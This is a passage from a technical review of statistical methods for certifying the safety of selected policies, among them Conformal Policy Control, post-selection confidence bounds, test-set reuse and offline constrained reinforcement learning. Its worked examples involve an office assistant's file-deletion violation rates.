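where N is the number of candidates, M is the number of test cases and δ is the allowed chance of error. With 1,000 candidates, a million cases and a δ of 5%, the margin is 0.22 percentage points. A plan that must work in 99% of cases has to work in 99.22% of the million. Luedtke and Ahmed's formula for a finite set of policies has the same form, but there N had to include every plan the optimizer could have produced. Here it includes only the plans that ACCESS generated before looking at the million cases.

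Dumouchelle and colleagues judged the final plans on another million cases. These are the results for the 20 largest knapsack problems, which involve choosing items to maximize profit under uncertain capacity constraints, with a 99% requirement:

| Method | Problems with an acceptable plan | Average profit lost against the best acceptable plan found |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average approximation, 1,000 cases | 0% | none acceptable |
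| Conservative formula based on tail averages | 35% | 0.89% |
| Conservative formula based on bell curves | 100% | 2.05% |
| ACCESS without the margin | 95% | 0.00% |
| ACCESS with the margin | 100% | 0.27% |

Across all three types of problem, the version with the margin always found an acceptable plan and lost at most 0.64% on average in any setting. Without the margin, ACCESS occasionally chose a plan that fell just short of the requirement, as expected when it picks the most profitable of many plans near the limit. The margin is larger than necessary for rare failures. With the exact binomial distribution, a plan would need to work in about 99.04% of the million cases instead of 99.22%.

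Sample average approximation used its full hour on these problems, while ACCESS averaged about two minutes. The comparison isn't quite fair, since ACCESS had more processor cores and a graphics card. ACCESS also needs a simulator that can produce a million new cases on demand, which developers of a language-model assistant rarely have.

### Conformal Policy Control

A Seldonian algorithm either returns a policy or rejects it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a way to restrain a new policy until its expected harm is acceptable. Developers need an older policy they know is safe, calibration runs from that policy that they kept out of training, and the probability each policy assigns to each action.

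Write π₀ for the safe policy and π₁ for the new one. For an action a, the restricted policy has a probability proportional to

min(π₁(a), β × π₀(a))

If the new policy takes an action much more often than the safe policy does, the action's probability is capped at β times its probability under the safe policy. A small enough β gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy.

Suppose the old assistant deletes a file in 2% of runs and the new one in 40%. A quarter of deletions are forbidden under either policy, so the violation rates are 0.5% and 10%, and the limit is 4%. In 400 calibration runs, the old assistant deletes eight files, two of them forbidden. To estimate the risk at a given β, the developers weight each run by how much more or less likely the restricted policy is than the old assistant to take the same action. They also add one imaginary run that has the largest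 possible weight and contains a violation.

The developers start with the smallest β and raise it until this estimate reaches 4%. At that point β is about 3.6, the assistant deletes files in 11% of runs, and the true violation rate is 2.7%. To run the restricted policy, the developers can draw each action from the new policy and accept or reject it at random, with probabilities chosen so that the accepted actions follow the restricted policy. This requires no retraining, and they can reuse the same two policies with a different limit.

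Here the calibration runs both choose β and justify it, which would ordinarily produce optimism bias. The imaginary violation and the order of the search offset this. Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the average relative change in β when one calibration run is replaced by another. The bound is close to α if no single run has much influence. In the example, turning one of the two violations into a permitted deletion would raise β by more than half, so a few rare violations can make the guarantee loose.

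The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. If none of the eight deletions had been forbidden, which happens one time in ten, the developers would have let the assistant delete files in a third of runs, with a true violation rate of 8.3%. Over all samples with eight deletions, the true rate averages 3.4%, but it exceeds 4% in more than a third of them. A Seldonian test gives stronger protection against unlucky samples, though it would probably reject the new assistant outright.

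One experiment tested the method on choosing which data to collect for three prediction problems, with at most 20% of choices allowed to break a constraint. The method kept to the limit, and in some cases the predictions were better than without control. A second experiment used a small language model to propose sequences in a simplified version of protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%, while the method held it near the chosen limit. Fairly loose limits, above 60%, gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because fewer evaluations went to infeasible proposals.

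Calculating the exact weights over several rounds takes too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover these experiments. It also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. Approving a policy as safe would require a much lower limit than any they tried.

### How reuse wears a test out

Suppose the developers have 150 assistants, all with a true violation rate of one in 10,000, the lowest rate they consider unacceptable. They test every assistant on the same 30,000 tasks. Each assistant has a 5% chance of passing with no violations, so on average 7.5 of them pass. If their errors are independent, there is a 99.95% chance that at least one passes.

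The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the assistants, so that each has a 0.033% chance of passing by luck. The number of runs must then satisfy

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05/150

which gives n = 80,060. The correction is valid whether or not the assistants make the same mistakes, though it asks for more than necessary when they do. It grows slowly: every tenfold increase in the number of assistants adds about 23,000 runs.

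The calculation assumes that the developers had all 150 assistants before they saw any test results. If they use each result to design the next assistant, there are more assistants they could have built. Suppose they learn only whether each one passed, and continue through all 150 rounds. There are up to 2¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of results, so the same correction requires about 1.07 million clean runs. If they stop at the first pass, 80,060 runs are still enough, because every earlier result must have been a failure, which leaves only one possible sequence. If they read the transcripts of failed runs, they learn far more than whether each assistant passed, and a simple count of pass/fail sequences is no longer enough for the correction.

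### The reusable holdout

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to answer many such questions from one test set. To illustrate the problem, it uses 10,000 random measurements unrelated to the labels. An analyst keeps 500 measurements that correlate with the labels in the same direction on both the training set and the holdout, then combines them into a classifier. The classifier scores above 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy is 50%.

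Their algorithm, Thresholdout, answers the analyst's questions without giving direct access to the holdout. For each question, it compares the answers on the training set and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs a new holdout. In the example, Thresholdout correctly reports an accuracy of about 50%.

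Because of the noise, changing any single sample would barely change the probability of each answer. An analyst who sees only these answers therefore can't fit a policy to the peculiarities of the holdout. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and, for large budgets, with the square root of the budget. The analyst can therefore ask thousands of questions if answers from the training set are usually right.

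However, it is poorly suited to rare harms, because the sample must also grow with 1/τ², where τ is the acceptable error in each answer. To distinguish a violation rate of one in 10,000 from zero, τ must be below 0.0001, so 1/τ² exceeds 100 million, before the other factors. The exact test, corrected for 150 assistants, needs only 80,060 clean runs.

### What reuse has done in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for years with less damage than these calculations might suggest. Recht and colleagues found no sign that years of tuning had inflated scores on ImageNet. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data, and another part decided the final ranking. Scores on the two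 parts usually agreed closely, with little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Reusing a test set to compare classifiers causes little overfitting, partly because the models are similar, as Mania and colleagues measured, and partly because the test sets are large. On ImageNet's 50,000 images, the best scorer among 1,000 equally good, independent classifiers would exceed its true accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points on average, which hardly matters for ranking classifiers.

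The same amount of reuse can ruin a test of a safety limit. If the true violation rate is 5% and each estimate uses 400 runs, the lowest of 1,000 independent estimates would be about 3.1 percentage points too low on average. A test for rare harms can fail with even fewer candidates. If 20 assistants each caused harm at the limit of one in 10,000 runs, and each was tested on its own 30,000 runs, at least one would show no harm 64% of the time.

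Recent searches over language-model prompts and settings resemble these small tests more than they resemble ImageNet. In Marchenko and Somov's search, the best of 36 prompts gained less than luck alone would have produced on average. A public test set can also end up in a later model's training data, and then it is no longer held out. The older results are reassuring about reusing large test sets to rank models, but they give little support to reusing a small test to check a policy against an absolute safety limit.

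### The cost of setting data aside

How much data to hold out is partly a matter of judgment. Thomas and colleagues held out 80% in their regression algorithm, and Chittepu and colleagues held out about 5% in their comparison of limits. *Safety Test*, another page of the UMass Amherst tutorial, uses 60% but calls that choice arbitrary and the best split an open question.

Holding out runs for testing often makes tuning only modestly worse. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, tuning on 80% of the runs instead of all of them increases error by about 12%. A bad split can do more harm to the test, which needs a minimum number of runs. Supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence takes at least 299 test runs, whether the developers have 1,000 runs in total or a million. Developers with only 200 runs can't support that limit, however they split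 them.

Rare harms make it harder to choose how many runs to hold out, because developers most need the violations for tuning. If a record of 10,000 runs contains 12 forbidden deletions, holding out 80% of the runs for testing leaves an average of 2.4 deletions for tuning. Retraining on all the data after the test doesn't solve this, because it produces a new, untested policy.

To avoid these losses, some researchers have looked for ways to select and evaluate on the same data. *SNPL* (2025) uses a selection method whose choice changes little when one sample changes, the same property that protects the reusable holdout. In its experiments, this method found acceptable policies more often than other approaches with the same guarantees. Conformal Policy Control also needs one fewer split than comparable methods. Prinster and colleagues note that those methods usually need three separate datasets,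 for training, tuning and calibration.

If developers can easily generate new runs, they don't have to hold back any tuning data for testing. For an office assistant, 30,000 fresh runs may take only computing time to generate, but a useful test also needs enough realistic tasks. Thirty thousand runs on 300 tasks are not independent draws from the situations the assistant will meet. If the assistant deletes the wrong file only in certain kinds of folder, and none of the 300 tasks includes such a folder, repeating each task a hundred times won't reveal the problem.

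## Confidence bounds that account for selection

Developers who can't run a fresh test can still get a valid upper bound from the runs they used to choose a version, if they widen the bound to account for the choice. In the earlier example, twenty assistants each have a true violation rate of 5% and are tested on their own 400 runs. The lowest estimate averages 2.96%. Adding the usual 1.645 standard errors, each 1.09 percentage points, gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.8%, which is still below the true rate. (The 4.4% given earlier used the smaller standard error implied by a measured rate of 3%.) The bound is too low whenever any of the twenty estimates falls more than 1.645 standard errors below 5%, which happens in 64% of searches instead of the intended 5%.

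### One bound for all twenty

*Simultaneous inference* makes the bounds wide enough that all twenty hold at once with 95% probability. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% chance of error among the versions, as in the earlier test of 150 assistants. Each then gets a bound with an error rate of 0.25%, which takes 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.645:

2.96 + 2.81 × 1.09 ≈ 6.0%

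If all twenty bounds hold, the chosen version's bound holds too, however the developers chose it. They can take the version with the lowest violation rate or the highest reward, or follow a hunch after studying the results. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) uses this property to build intervals for a chosen policy without restricting the selection rule.

Developers who know how strongly the versions' errors are correlated can use a smaller margin. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of 0.75, a margin of about 2.4 standard errors is enough.

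The bell curve is a rough approximation for so few violations. With 12 violations in 400 runs, the exact binomial bound at the same confidence is 6.2%. To show that the winner of twenty is below the 4% limit, the developers can accept at most five violations in its 400 runs, compared with nine for a version fixed in advance.

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.8 standard errors for twenty to 3.9 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million. But a candidate that fails half its runs widens the bound as much as one with a real chance of being selected.

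### Conditioning on the winner

*Conditional inference* starts from the distribution of the winner's estimate, given that it won. Suppose version 7 has the lowest measured rate and the runner-up measures r. Holding the other versions' results fixed, version 7 wins only if its own estimate is below r. Its estimate therefore follows a bell curve with everything above r cut off. The 95% upper bound is the true rate C that solves

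Φ((ĉ − C)/s) / Φ((r − C)/s) = 0.05

where ĉ is the winner's measured rate, s is the standard error, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve quantity is below x. If r is far above ĉ, the denominator is close to 1 and the formula gives the ordinary bound.

The bound becomes very wide when the runner-up is close. Suppose the winner's measured rate is 2.96% and the runner-up's is 3.06%. If the winner's true rate were 10%, or even 20%, it would win only with an unusually low estimate, and most such estimates would be just under 3.06%. The measured 2.96% is therefore compatible with almost any high true rate.

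*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) develops this approach and proposes a *hybrid* that limits the interval's width. The hybrid first calculates a simultaneous interval with a much smaller error rate, usually 0.5%. It then applies the conditional method while also assuming that the true value lies inside that interval, and adjusts the confidence level to account for the chance that it doesn't. The final interval can't extend beyond the simultaneous one.

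They use two-sided intervals for the largest estimate. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) derives a one-sided hybrid bound for independent, normally distributed estimates, and reversing the signs turns it into an upper bound on cost. The table gives results for the twenty assistants when the winner measures 2.96%. It fixes the standard error at 1.09 percentage points, so the largest figures are rough.

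| Gap between winner and runner-up | Conditional bound | Hybrid bound | Simultaneous bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 39% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 points | 10.2% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| 1 point | 6.7% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 2 points | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Very large | 4.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |

With twenty equally good versions, the average gap is half a point. The simultaneous bound is then the tightest of the three, and it stays the tightest until the gap exceeds about 1.3 points.

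This seems to conflict with Andrews and colleagues' finding that hybrid intervals are usually the shortest. They reanalysed an experiment in which a charity sent each of 50,083 people one of 37 versions of a fundraising letter. The best version raised an average of $1.52 per person. They also simulated the experiment 10,000 times, treating the original averages as the true ones.

| Method | 95% interval for the winning letter | Median width in simulations | Simulations in which the interval held |
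|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $0.83 to $2.20 | $1.88 | 92% |
| Simultaneous | $0.40 to $2.63 | $3.08 | 100% |
| Conditional | −$47.66 to $1.42 | $5.91 | 97% |
| Hybrid | $0.19 to $1.47 | $2.56 | 97% |

The hybrid interval is much shorter than the simultaneous one only because its upper end is lower. Its lower end is $0.19, which is worse than the simultaneous interval's $0.40. Since the goal is to raise donations but reduce violations, the lower end for donations corresponds to the upper bound on a violation rate. A safety bound uses only that end, where the hybrid has no advantage when the candidates are close.

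Andrews and colleagues assume that the estimates follow a joint normal distribution with known or estimable correlations. Their conditional and hybrid methods have different guarantees. If version 7 wins, the conditional bound is wrong in at most 5% of the searches that version 7 wins. The hybrid and simultaneous bounds are wrong in at most 5% of all searches, but they can fail almost every time a particular version wins if that version is bad and wins only when its estimate is extraordinarily low. Developers who will release whichever version wins can reasonably accept this weaker guarantee, since it limits how often they release a version with a misleading bound. Someone who asks about version 7 because it won needs the conditional guarantee.

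### The zoom correction

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) improves on the Bonferroni correction by assigning less of the error allowance to candidates that have little chance of winning. In its simplest algorithm, adapted here so that the lowest rate wins, the developers start with the Bonferroni margin for all twenty versions and look at the version with the highest measured rate. If that rate is more than four margins above the winner's, they drop the version, deduct a small amount from the error allowance, and recalculate the margin for the remaining nineteen. They repeat this until the next version's rate is too close to the winner's to drop it.

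The resulting interval contains the winner's true value with at least 95% probability across all searches. The method requires only a limit on how often each estimate misses by a given amount. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and we don't need to know how they are correlated. When there is a single strong candidate, the interval approaches the ordinary one.

The zoom interval doesn't help much with the twenty assistants. It is two-sided, so the starting margin is 3.02 standard errors, or 3.3 points. A version drops out only if its measured violation rate is above 16%. None of the twenty comes near that, and the upper end of the interval is 6.3%, slightly higher than the one-sided Bonferroni bound. If fifteen versions dropped out, the margin would fall to about 2.6 standard errors. Violation rates also get noisier as they rise, so the developers would need the variant of the method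 that allows for unequal noise.

Zrnic and Fithian tested zoom intervals on public rankings of AI models. The models answer the same questions or compete against each other, so their scores depend on one another in ways that are hard to describe, which makes the conditional and hybrid methods difficult to apply. The zoom intervals were shorter than Bonferroni's on all four measures they tried. They also used the method to list, with 90% confidence, the models that might truly be the best. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, the list based on win rates shrank from nine models to six, and the list based on a rating fitted to the same votes shrank from two to one. Zrnic and Fithian consider the hybrid method typically more powerful when estimates follow a bell curve with known correlations, and they suggest using a zoom interval as its first step.

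### Making the choice partly random

The conditional bound is wide because of the sharp cutoff at the runner-up's estimate. If the developers choose partly at random, a version with a slightly worse estimate is less likely to be chosen but isn't ruled out.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, use the *exponential mechanism*. When the developers pick one version and want a low violation rate, each version's chance of being picked is proportional to

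exp(−ĉᵢ / (τ × σ))

where ĉᵢ is its measured rate, σ is the spread of the measured rates across versions, and τ controls the randomness. A smaller τ brings the choice closer to always taking the lowest rate. The developers set τ by deciding how much worse the chosen estimate may be than the lowest one, on average. If they allow one unit of σ, then τ is 1/ln 20, or about a third. That is only an upper limit on the loss. For a typical set of twenty estimates, they still pick the lowest about two times in three, and a version half a point higher is about a quarter as likely to win as the lowest.

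The formula gives the exact probability of every choice, so it also gives the distribution of the winner's estimate. The developers multiply the bell curve by the probability that the version would win with each possible estimate, instead of cutting the curve off. For the twenty assistants, this lowers the conditional upper bound from 10.2% to roughly 7% when the lowest version wins by half a point. This bound is higher than the simultaneous bound of 6.0%, but it holds for the particular version that won.

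Bakshi and colleagues compared the lengths of 95% intervals when selecting the best three candidates. For pass/fail outcomes, intervals from the sharp-cutoff method were 70% longer than theirs when the candidates were close and 18.5% longer when the candidates were well separated. For bell-curve data, the sharp-cutoff intervals were 452% and 99% longer. Bakshi and colleagues' intervals were also no longer than those from the zoom correction. Splitting the data in half gave intervals of similar length but chose noticeably worse candidates.

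For pass/fail data, the guarantee is approximate and relies on a large sample. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 runs, 400 runs are far too few for the approximation to make sense. The developers must also accept the first random draw. If they redraw until they get a version they like, the formula no longer describes how they chose.

### Adding noise for stability

In *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, Zrnic and Jordan (2022) also randomize the choice, but their bound depends only on how much the choice reveals about the data. A selection method is *η-stable* if someone who knows the method and the true rates, but hasn't seen the runs, could make a random guess whose probabilities nearly match those of the actual choice. This means that no choice is more than e^η times as likely under the method as under the guess, apart from a small allowance for unusual data.

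For an η-stable choice, an ordinary interval is valid if the developers calculate it with an error rate of αe^(−η) instead of α. The small allowance adds to the final error. When η is zero, the choice gives no information about the runs, so the interval needs no correction. The correction works for every selection rule with the same stability, even if the runs are not independent.

The developers can make the choice among twenty versions stable by adding random noise to each measured rate before picking the lowest. Zrnic and Jordan use noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. With an η of 1 and half the error reserved for the small allowance, their formula gives a two-sided 95% margin of 2.6 standard errors, compared with 3.0 for Bonferroni. But the added noise has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, which makes the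 choice almost random when the versions differ by a point or two.

Splitting the runs works much better here. The developers could choose a version using 43% of the runs, test it on the rest, and get an interval of the same width. Each estimate they used to choose would have about 1.7 points of noise. But Zrnic and Jordan's method led to better choices than splitting in their simulation of choosing the most relevant of 50 to 200 variables from only 50 observations. For a small number of separately tested policies, the stability formula requires too much noise to be useful.

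### Which true rate the bound should cover

A correction that is accurate for one purpose can mislead when used for another. Berman and colleagues distinguish seven targets for a correction. Three compare the estimate with the true value of the chosen option: the average error, the average squared error, and how often the confidence interval contains that value. Three more apply the same measures to the true value of the best option. The seventh is regret.

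For approving a version, the most relevant measure is how often an interval covers the chosen version's true rate. Based on simulations with two options and 20 to 100 observations in total, Berman and colleagues recommend sample splitting for this purpose when the options are equally good. They prefer the hybrid method or their own *empirical likelihood* intervals when the difference is moderate, and the ordinary interval when it is large. They recommend other methods for reducing the average error, such as cross-fitting when the options are tied. Cross-fitting chooses an option on each half of the data, measures it on the other half, and averages the two results. But the two halves may choose different options, so the average can describe a mixture of two policies rather than the one the developers release.

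Their empirical likelihood method compares how well different possible true values fit the observed data, without assuming a bell curve. It gave the most reliable intervals for pass/fail outcomes. In small samples, the intervals from the hybrid method and from sample splitting contained the true value too rarely. For splitting, the cause is probably the t-interval they used, since an exact binomial bound on fresh runs doesn't have this problem. Their theorem for empirical likelihood applies to the true value of the best option, which may not be the option chosen. If the best version has a true violation rate of 3% and the developers chose one with 5%, an upper bound of 4% is correct for the best version but too low for the one they will release.

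### Choosing by reward among the versions that pass

Developers more often look for the most useful version that stays within the limit. The method of Andrews and colleagues allows for choosing a version by one measurement and calculating an interval for another. If the errors in reward and cost are independent and the developers ignore cost when choosing, the ordinary bound is correct. If the errors are correlated, choosing by reward also shifts the cost estimate, and the cutoffs depend on the correlation.

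A cost filter also imposes a cutoff. Suppose the developers know each version's reward exactly, test each version on its own runs, and choose the one with the highest reward among those that measure 4% or less. Whether the versions with higher rewards than version 7 failed the filter depends only on their own runs, so it doesn't affect version 7's estimate. Given that version 7 was chosen, its estimate therefore follows a bell curve cut off at 4%, and the earlier formula applies with r equal to 4%.

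The conditional upper bound is 4.2% if version 7 measures 2%, 6.7% if it measures 3%, and about 40% if it measures 3.9%. An optimizer that trades safety for usefulness will tend to choose versions near the limit, where the conditional bound is almost useless. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* gives the same warning about policies that barely satisfy the conditions for selecting them. The simultaneous bound at 3.9% is about 7.0%, which is far above the limit but still informative.

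The calculation is harder when versions share runs, because one easy batch can help several of them pass. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) notes that exact conditional intervals require substantial computation when there are many candidates or ties, but simultaneous intervals handle ties without extra work.

Building the correction into the filter is simpler. If the developers consider only versions with at most five violations in 400 runs, there is less than a 5% chance that any version with a true violation rate above 4% passes. They can then choose among the remaining versions by reward or any other criterion, and the guarantee still holds. A version with a true rate of 1% passes this filter about 79% of the time, but one with a true rate of 3% passes only about 2%.

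### When nobody can write down the rule

To use a conditional or hybrid bound, developers must know whether they would still have chosen version 7 if its measured rate had been different. They can answer this if their rule was to take the version with the lowest rate, or if they used a fixed filter. But if they read the transcripts, dropped two versions whose behaviour worried them, and relaxed the filter after seeing the results, they can't reliably say what they would have done with other data. The exponential mechanism avoids this problem only if it makes the final choice, using a list of versions and a score that the developers fixed beforehand.

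Simultaneous bounds and the zoom correction require a complete list of candidates, including abandoned ones, but they don't require a rule for choosing among them. As with the 150 assistants, if developers use one version's results to design the next, the list must also include the versions they might have built if the results had been different.

All these methods also assume that each version's estimate would be unbiased if nobody had selected it. This assumption fails if the runs behind the estimate were also used to train the weights. Twenty checkpoints from one training run can all look too safe on the training tasks before anyone compares them, and correcting for a choice among twenty does not remove that bias. To account for it, the Bonferroni correction would have to cover every model that training could have produced. For the network with 7 billion weights, the formula gives a margin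 of about 394,000 standard errors.

If the developers trained on other data and use these runs only to compare twenty frozen checkpoints, the case is the same as the twenty-version example, and the bounds above apply.

Stability could in principle cover training, because it doesn't require a description of the rule. The margin also grows slowly with η. When η is 10, the error rate falls from 5% to about 2 in a million, and the one-sided margin is about 4.6 standard errors, or 5 points with 400 runs. The small allowance for unusual data would add to the error. But the developers would have to prove that the whole training process was that stable, and they have no such proof for ordinary training. To get one, they would probably need to limit each run's influence and add noise throughout training, which could make the assistant less useful.

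## Experiments in which the true cost is known

Proofs and bounds give the direction of the error or an upper limit on it, but not its size in a given problem. In a simulator, researchers can calculate a policy's true cost and compare it with the estimate the optimizer used. A labelled test set allows nearly the same comparison for a classifier.

### One dataset or two

A flexible classifier can meet a limit on its training data just by memorizing those cases. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, tried to prevent this by enforcing the limit on separate data. Their training method is a game between two players. One adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors plus a penalty for each broken limit, and the other raises the penalty on any limit that remains broken. Both players normally use the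 same data, but here the player who sets the penalties has a separate dataset.

This should help because there is only one penalty per limit, and a handful of numbers can't memorize much. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the penalties can take only finitely many values, and each combination of penalties produces one classifier from the first dataset. The second dataset can then influence only the choice among the classifiers on that list. Cotter and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the costs of all these classifiers on the second dataset are within

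B √((m ln(10A/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n))

of their true costs. Here m is the number of limits, n the size of the second dataset, B the range of the constraint cost, A the largest possible loss and ε the precision of the optimization. The size of the classifier doesn't appear. If A and B are 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 5%, the formula gives about 3 percentage points for four limits and 16,280 cases, but 20 points for eight limits and 730 cases. Two of their experiments had datasets of these sizes, so the guarantee would be of some use in the larger one and almost none in the smaller. The experiments also used simpler algorithms that the theorem doesn't cover.

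One experiment used simulated data that made overfitting easy. Given 1,000 features, the classifier had to tell which of two overlapping clusters each point came from and find at least 97% of the points in one of them. When the penalties were set using separate data, classifiers came closer to 97% on new points, though they were slightly less accurate overall. The benefit was largest for a neural network with 100 hidden units and smallest for a linear classifier, which fits the idea that flexibility causes the problem.

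Cotter and colleagues then used four real datasets. One task was to predict which communities have high crime rates, with a limit on false alarms for each of eight groups of communities. Another was to match business listings, with 19 limits, most requiring the classifier to find 95% of the matches in a particular country. The other two were to predict high incomes from census records and reoffending from the COMPAS court data, each with limits for four groups of people. Both methods used the same total amount of data. The table shows how far the classifier exceeded its worst limit, in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs. A negative number means it met every limit.

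| Task | Excess in training, one dataset | Excess on test data, one dataset | Excess on test data, two datasets | Test error, one dataset | Test error, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 0 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business listings | 2.6 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Incomes | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Reoffending | −0.5 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

With one dataset, the classifiers for crime, incomes and reoffending met their limits in training but exceeded them on the test data. Enforcing the limits on a second dataset removed at least half of the excess in all three tasks, but error rates rose, partly because the player adjusting the classifier had only half as much data. The second dataset didn't help with the business listings. Those classifiers exceeded their limits even on the data used to enforce them, and some countries may have had too few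 examples. A more conventional version of the game gave similar results, except that on the business listings the second dataset raised the error rate from 23.2% to 26.7% and still barely changed the excess.

The small differences in the table may be noise, because all 100 runs of a task share one test set and averaging doesn't remove its sampling error. The crime test set has only 499 communities, and its figure of −0.8 is probably luck, since nothing in the method pushes the cost below the limit. A method with an average excess near zero could also break the limit in about half of all runs. As in the split method that Xue and colleagues tested, the second dataset removes much of the optimism bias but adds no margin for sampling noise.

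### Ten thousand random decision problems

Unlike a classifier's decisions, an agent's actions affect which situations it sees next. This makes an agent's cost harder to estimate from old records, because the developers have to work out how often a new policy would reach situations that the old policy rarely visited.

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 10,000 randomly generated decision problems. Each had 50 situations with four possible actions, and each action led at random to one of four further situations. The agent earned a reward for reaching a hard-to-reach goal. Three of the actions had random costs and the fourth had none, so some policy always met the limit, which was an average cost of 0.1 per step, with later steps counting for less. The data came from a policy that earned most of the available reward and had a true cost of either 0.09 or 0.11.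 Each dataset contained between 10 and 2,000 trajectories of at most 50 steps.

The most direct method is to estimate from the records where each action leads, then find the best policy for that estimated problem. But ten trajectories contain at most 500 steps, spread unevenly over 200 combinations of situation and action. Suppose three rarely used actions each lead to a costly region half the time, and the records show one attempt at each. The chance that at least one of them looks safe is 7/8. The optimizer will tend to choose that action, whose estimated risk is zero but whose true risk is one half, and the same error can occur in many other situations. On small datasets, this method far exceeded the limit and still earned no more reward than the old policy.

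A common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one, where records are plentiful. Lee and colleagues tried an existing method that departs from the old policy only for actions with enough records. They also tried a simple version of their own algorithm, COptiDICE, which penalizes the new policy for visiting situations or taking actions that differ from those in the records. Both methods improved the reward and came closer to meeting the limit, but neither met it reliably. Staying close makes the cost estimate more accurate, but the optimizer can still choose a policy whose estimated cost is right at the limit. And if the old policy has a cost of 0.11, the new one is kept close to a policy that breaks the limit. With records from that old policy, every method that lacked an upper bound on cost severely broke the limit.

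The full version of COptiDICE constrains an upper bound. The ordinary cost estimate is the average of w × c over the recorded steps, where c is the cost of a step. The weight w is the new policy's frequency of being in that situation and taking that action, divided by the old policy's frequency. As in the reweighting method of Xue and colleagues, an imagined adversary puts more weight on costly records. The reweighted records must still form a consistent flow from each situation to the next, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original records (a measure of how much the weights have changed) can be at most ε. For small ε, the adversary can raise the estimate by up to about

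σ √(2ε)

where σ is the standard deviation of w × c. A policy that relies on actions with few records has some very large weights, so σ is large and the policy needs a wider margin. The bound therefore penalizes just those actions that the direct method exploits.

When the old policy's cost was 0.09, COptiDICE kept to the limit much more strictly than the other methods. When it was 0.11, COptiDICE was the only method that generally met the limit. Its reward fell on the smallest datasets but was still higher than the direct method's. Results were similar in four simulated robot-control tasks, where the version without the upper bound often exceeded the limit even when 80% of the recorded trajectories were safe.

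Lee and colleagues report the mean true cost over the 10,000 problems, and this mean can be below 0.1 even if many individual policies exceed 0.1. The confidence level of the bound is also unclear. In the random problems they set ε to 0.1/N, where N is the number of trajectories, so the margin is about 0.45σ/√N. For 50-step trajectories, this would be as much as three standard errors if the steps were independent, but successive steps in a trajectory are related. The bound comes from an earlier method, CoinDICE, whose large-sample guarantee is for a policy supplied to the method. COptiDICE uses the same data to choose the policy and to bound its cost, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

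### Weights that leave out where the policy goes

COptiDICE did less well in later tests. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025, *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*) ran it on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. With the limit scaled to 1.0, its average cost was 1.78, 1.47 and 1.58 in the three groups of tasks, and it exceeded the limit in 25 of the 38. They describe COptiDICE as constraining the estimated cost, without the upper bound, so they may have tested the weaker version.

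Newer variants of the same approach ignore part of the gradient during training. This *semi-gradient* shortcut makes training more stable and raises the reward in large problems. As their main finding, Kim, Seo and colleagues prove that it also changes the meaning of the weights. The new weights measure how much more often the policy takes an action in a given situation, but not how much more often it reaches that situation. Suppose an office assistant's old policy spent 5% of its steps in shared folders, where deletions are risky, and the new policy would spend 40% of them there. A cost estimate that uses these weights would still count shared folders as 5% of the steps.

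This error has nothing to do with selection. It would remain with unlimited records and with a policy that nobody had optimized, so none of the corrections for the optimizer's curse would remove it. Kim, Seo and colleagues instead calculate the missing part of the weights in a separate step. They tested the repair by estimating the total reward of policies for three simulated robots:

| Robot | Typical error with semi-gradient weights | Typical error after the repair |
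|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.6 | 20.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.6 | 26.4 |
| Walker2d | 111.6 | 9.2 |

The CORSDICE algorithm uses the repaired weights to estimate cost during training. Its average cost was below the limit in all 38 tasks, but in two of them it was just below the limit, at 0.99. Each average covers five separately trained policies, so some of the policies in those two tasks may well have exceeded the limit.

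### Refitting only the predictive model

Analysts often guard against overfitting by predicting each case with a model that hasn't seen it. This is sound for a policy fixed in advance, but it can make the optimizer's curse worse if the policy came from the same data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) measured this effect for rules that decide whom to treat on a fixed budget, such as which 20% of customers should get a special offer. The experiments measure benefit, so the curse makes the estimates too high. If they measured cost, the same error would make the estimates too low.

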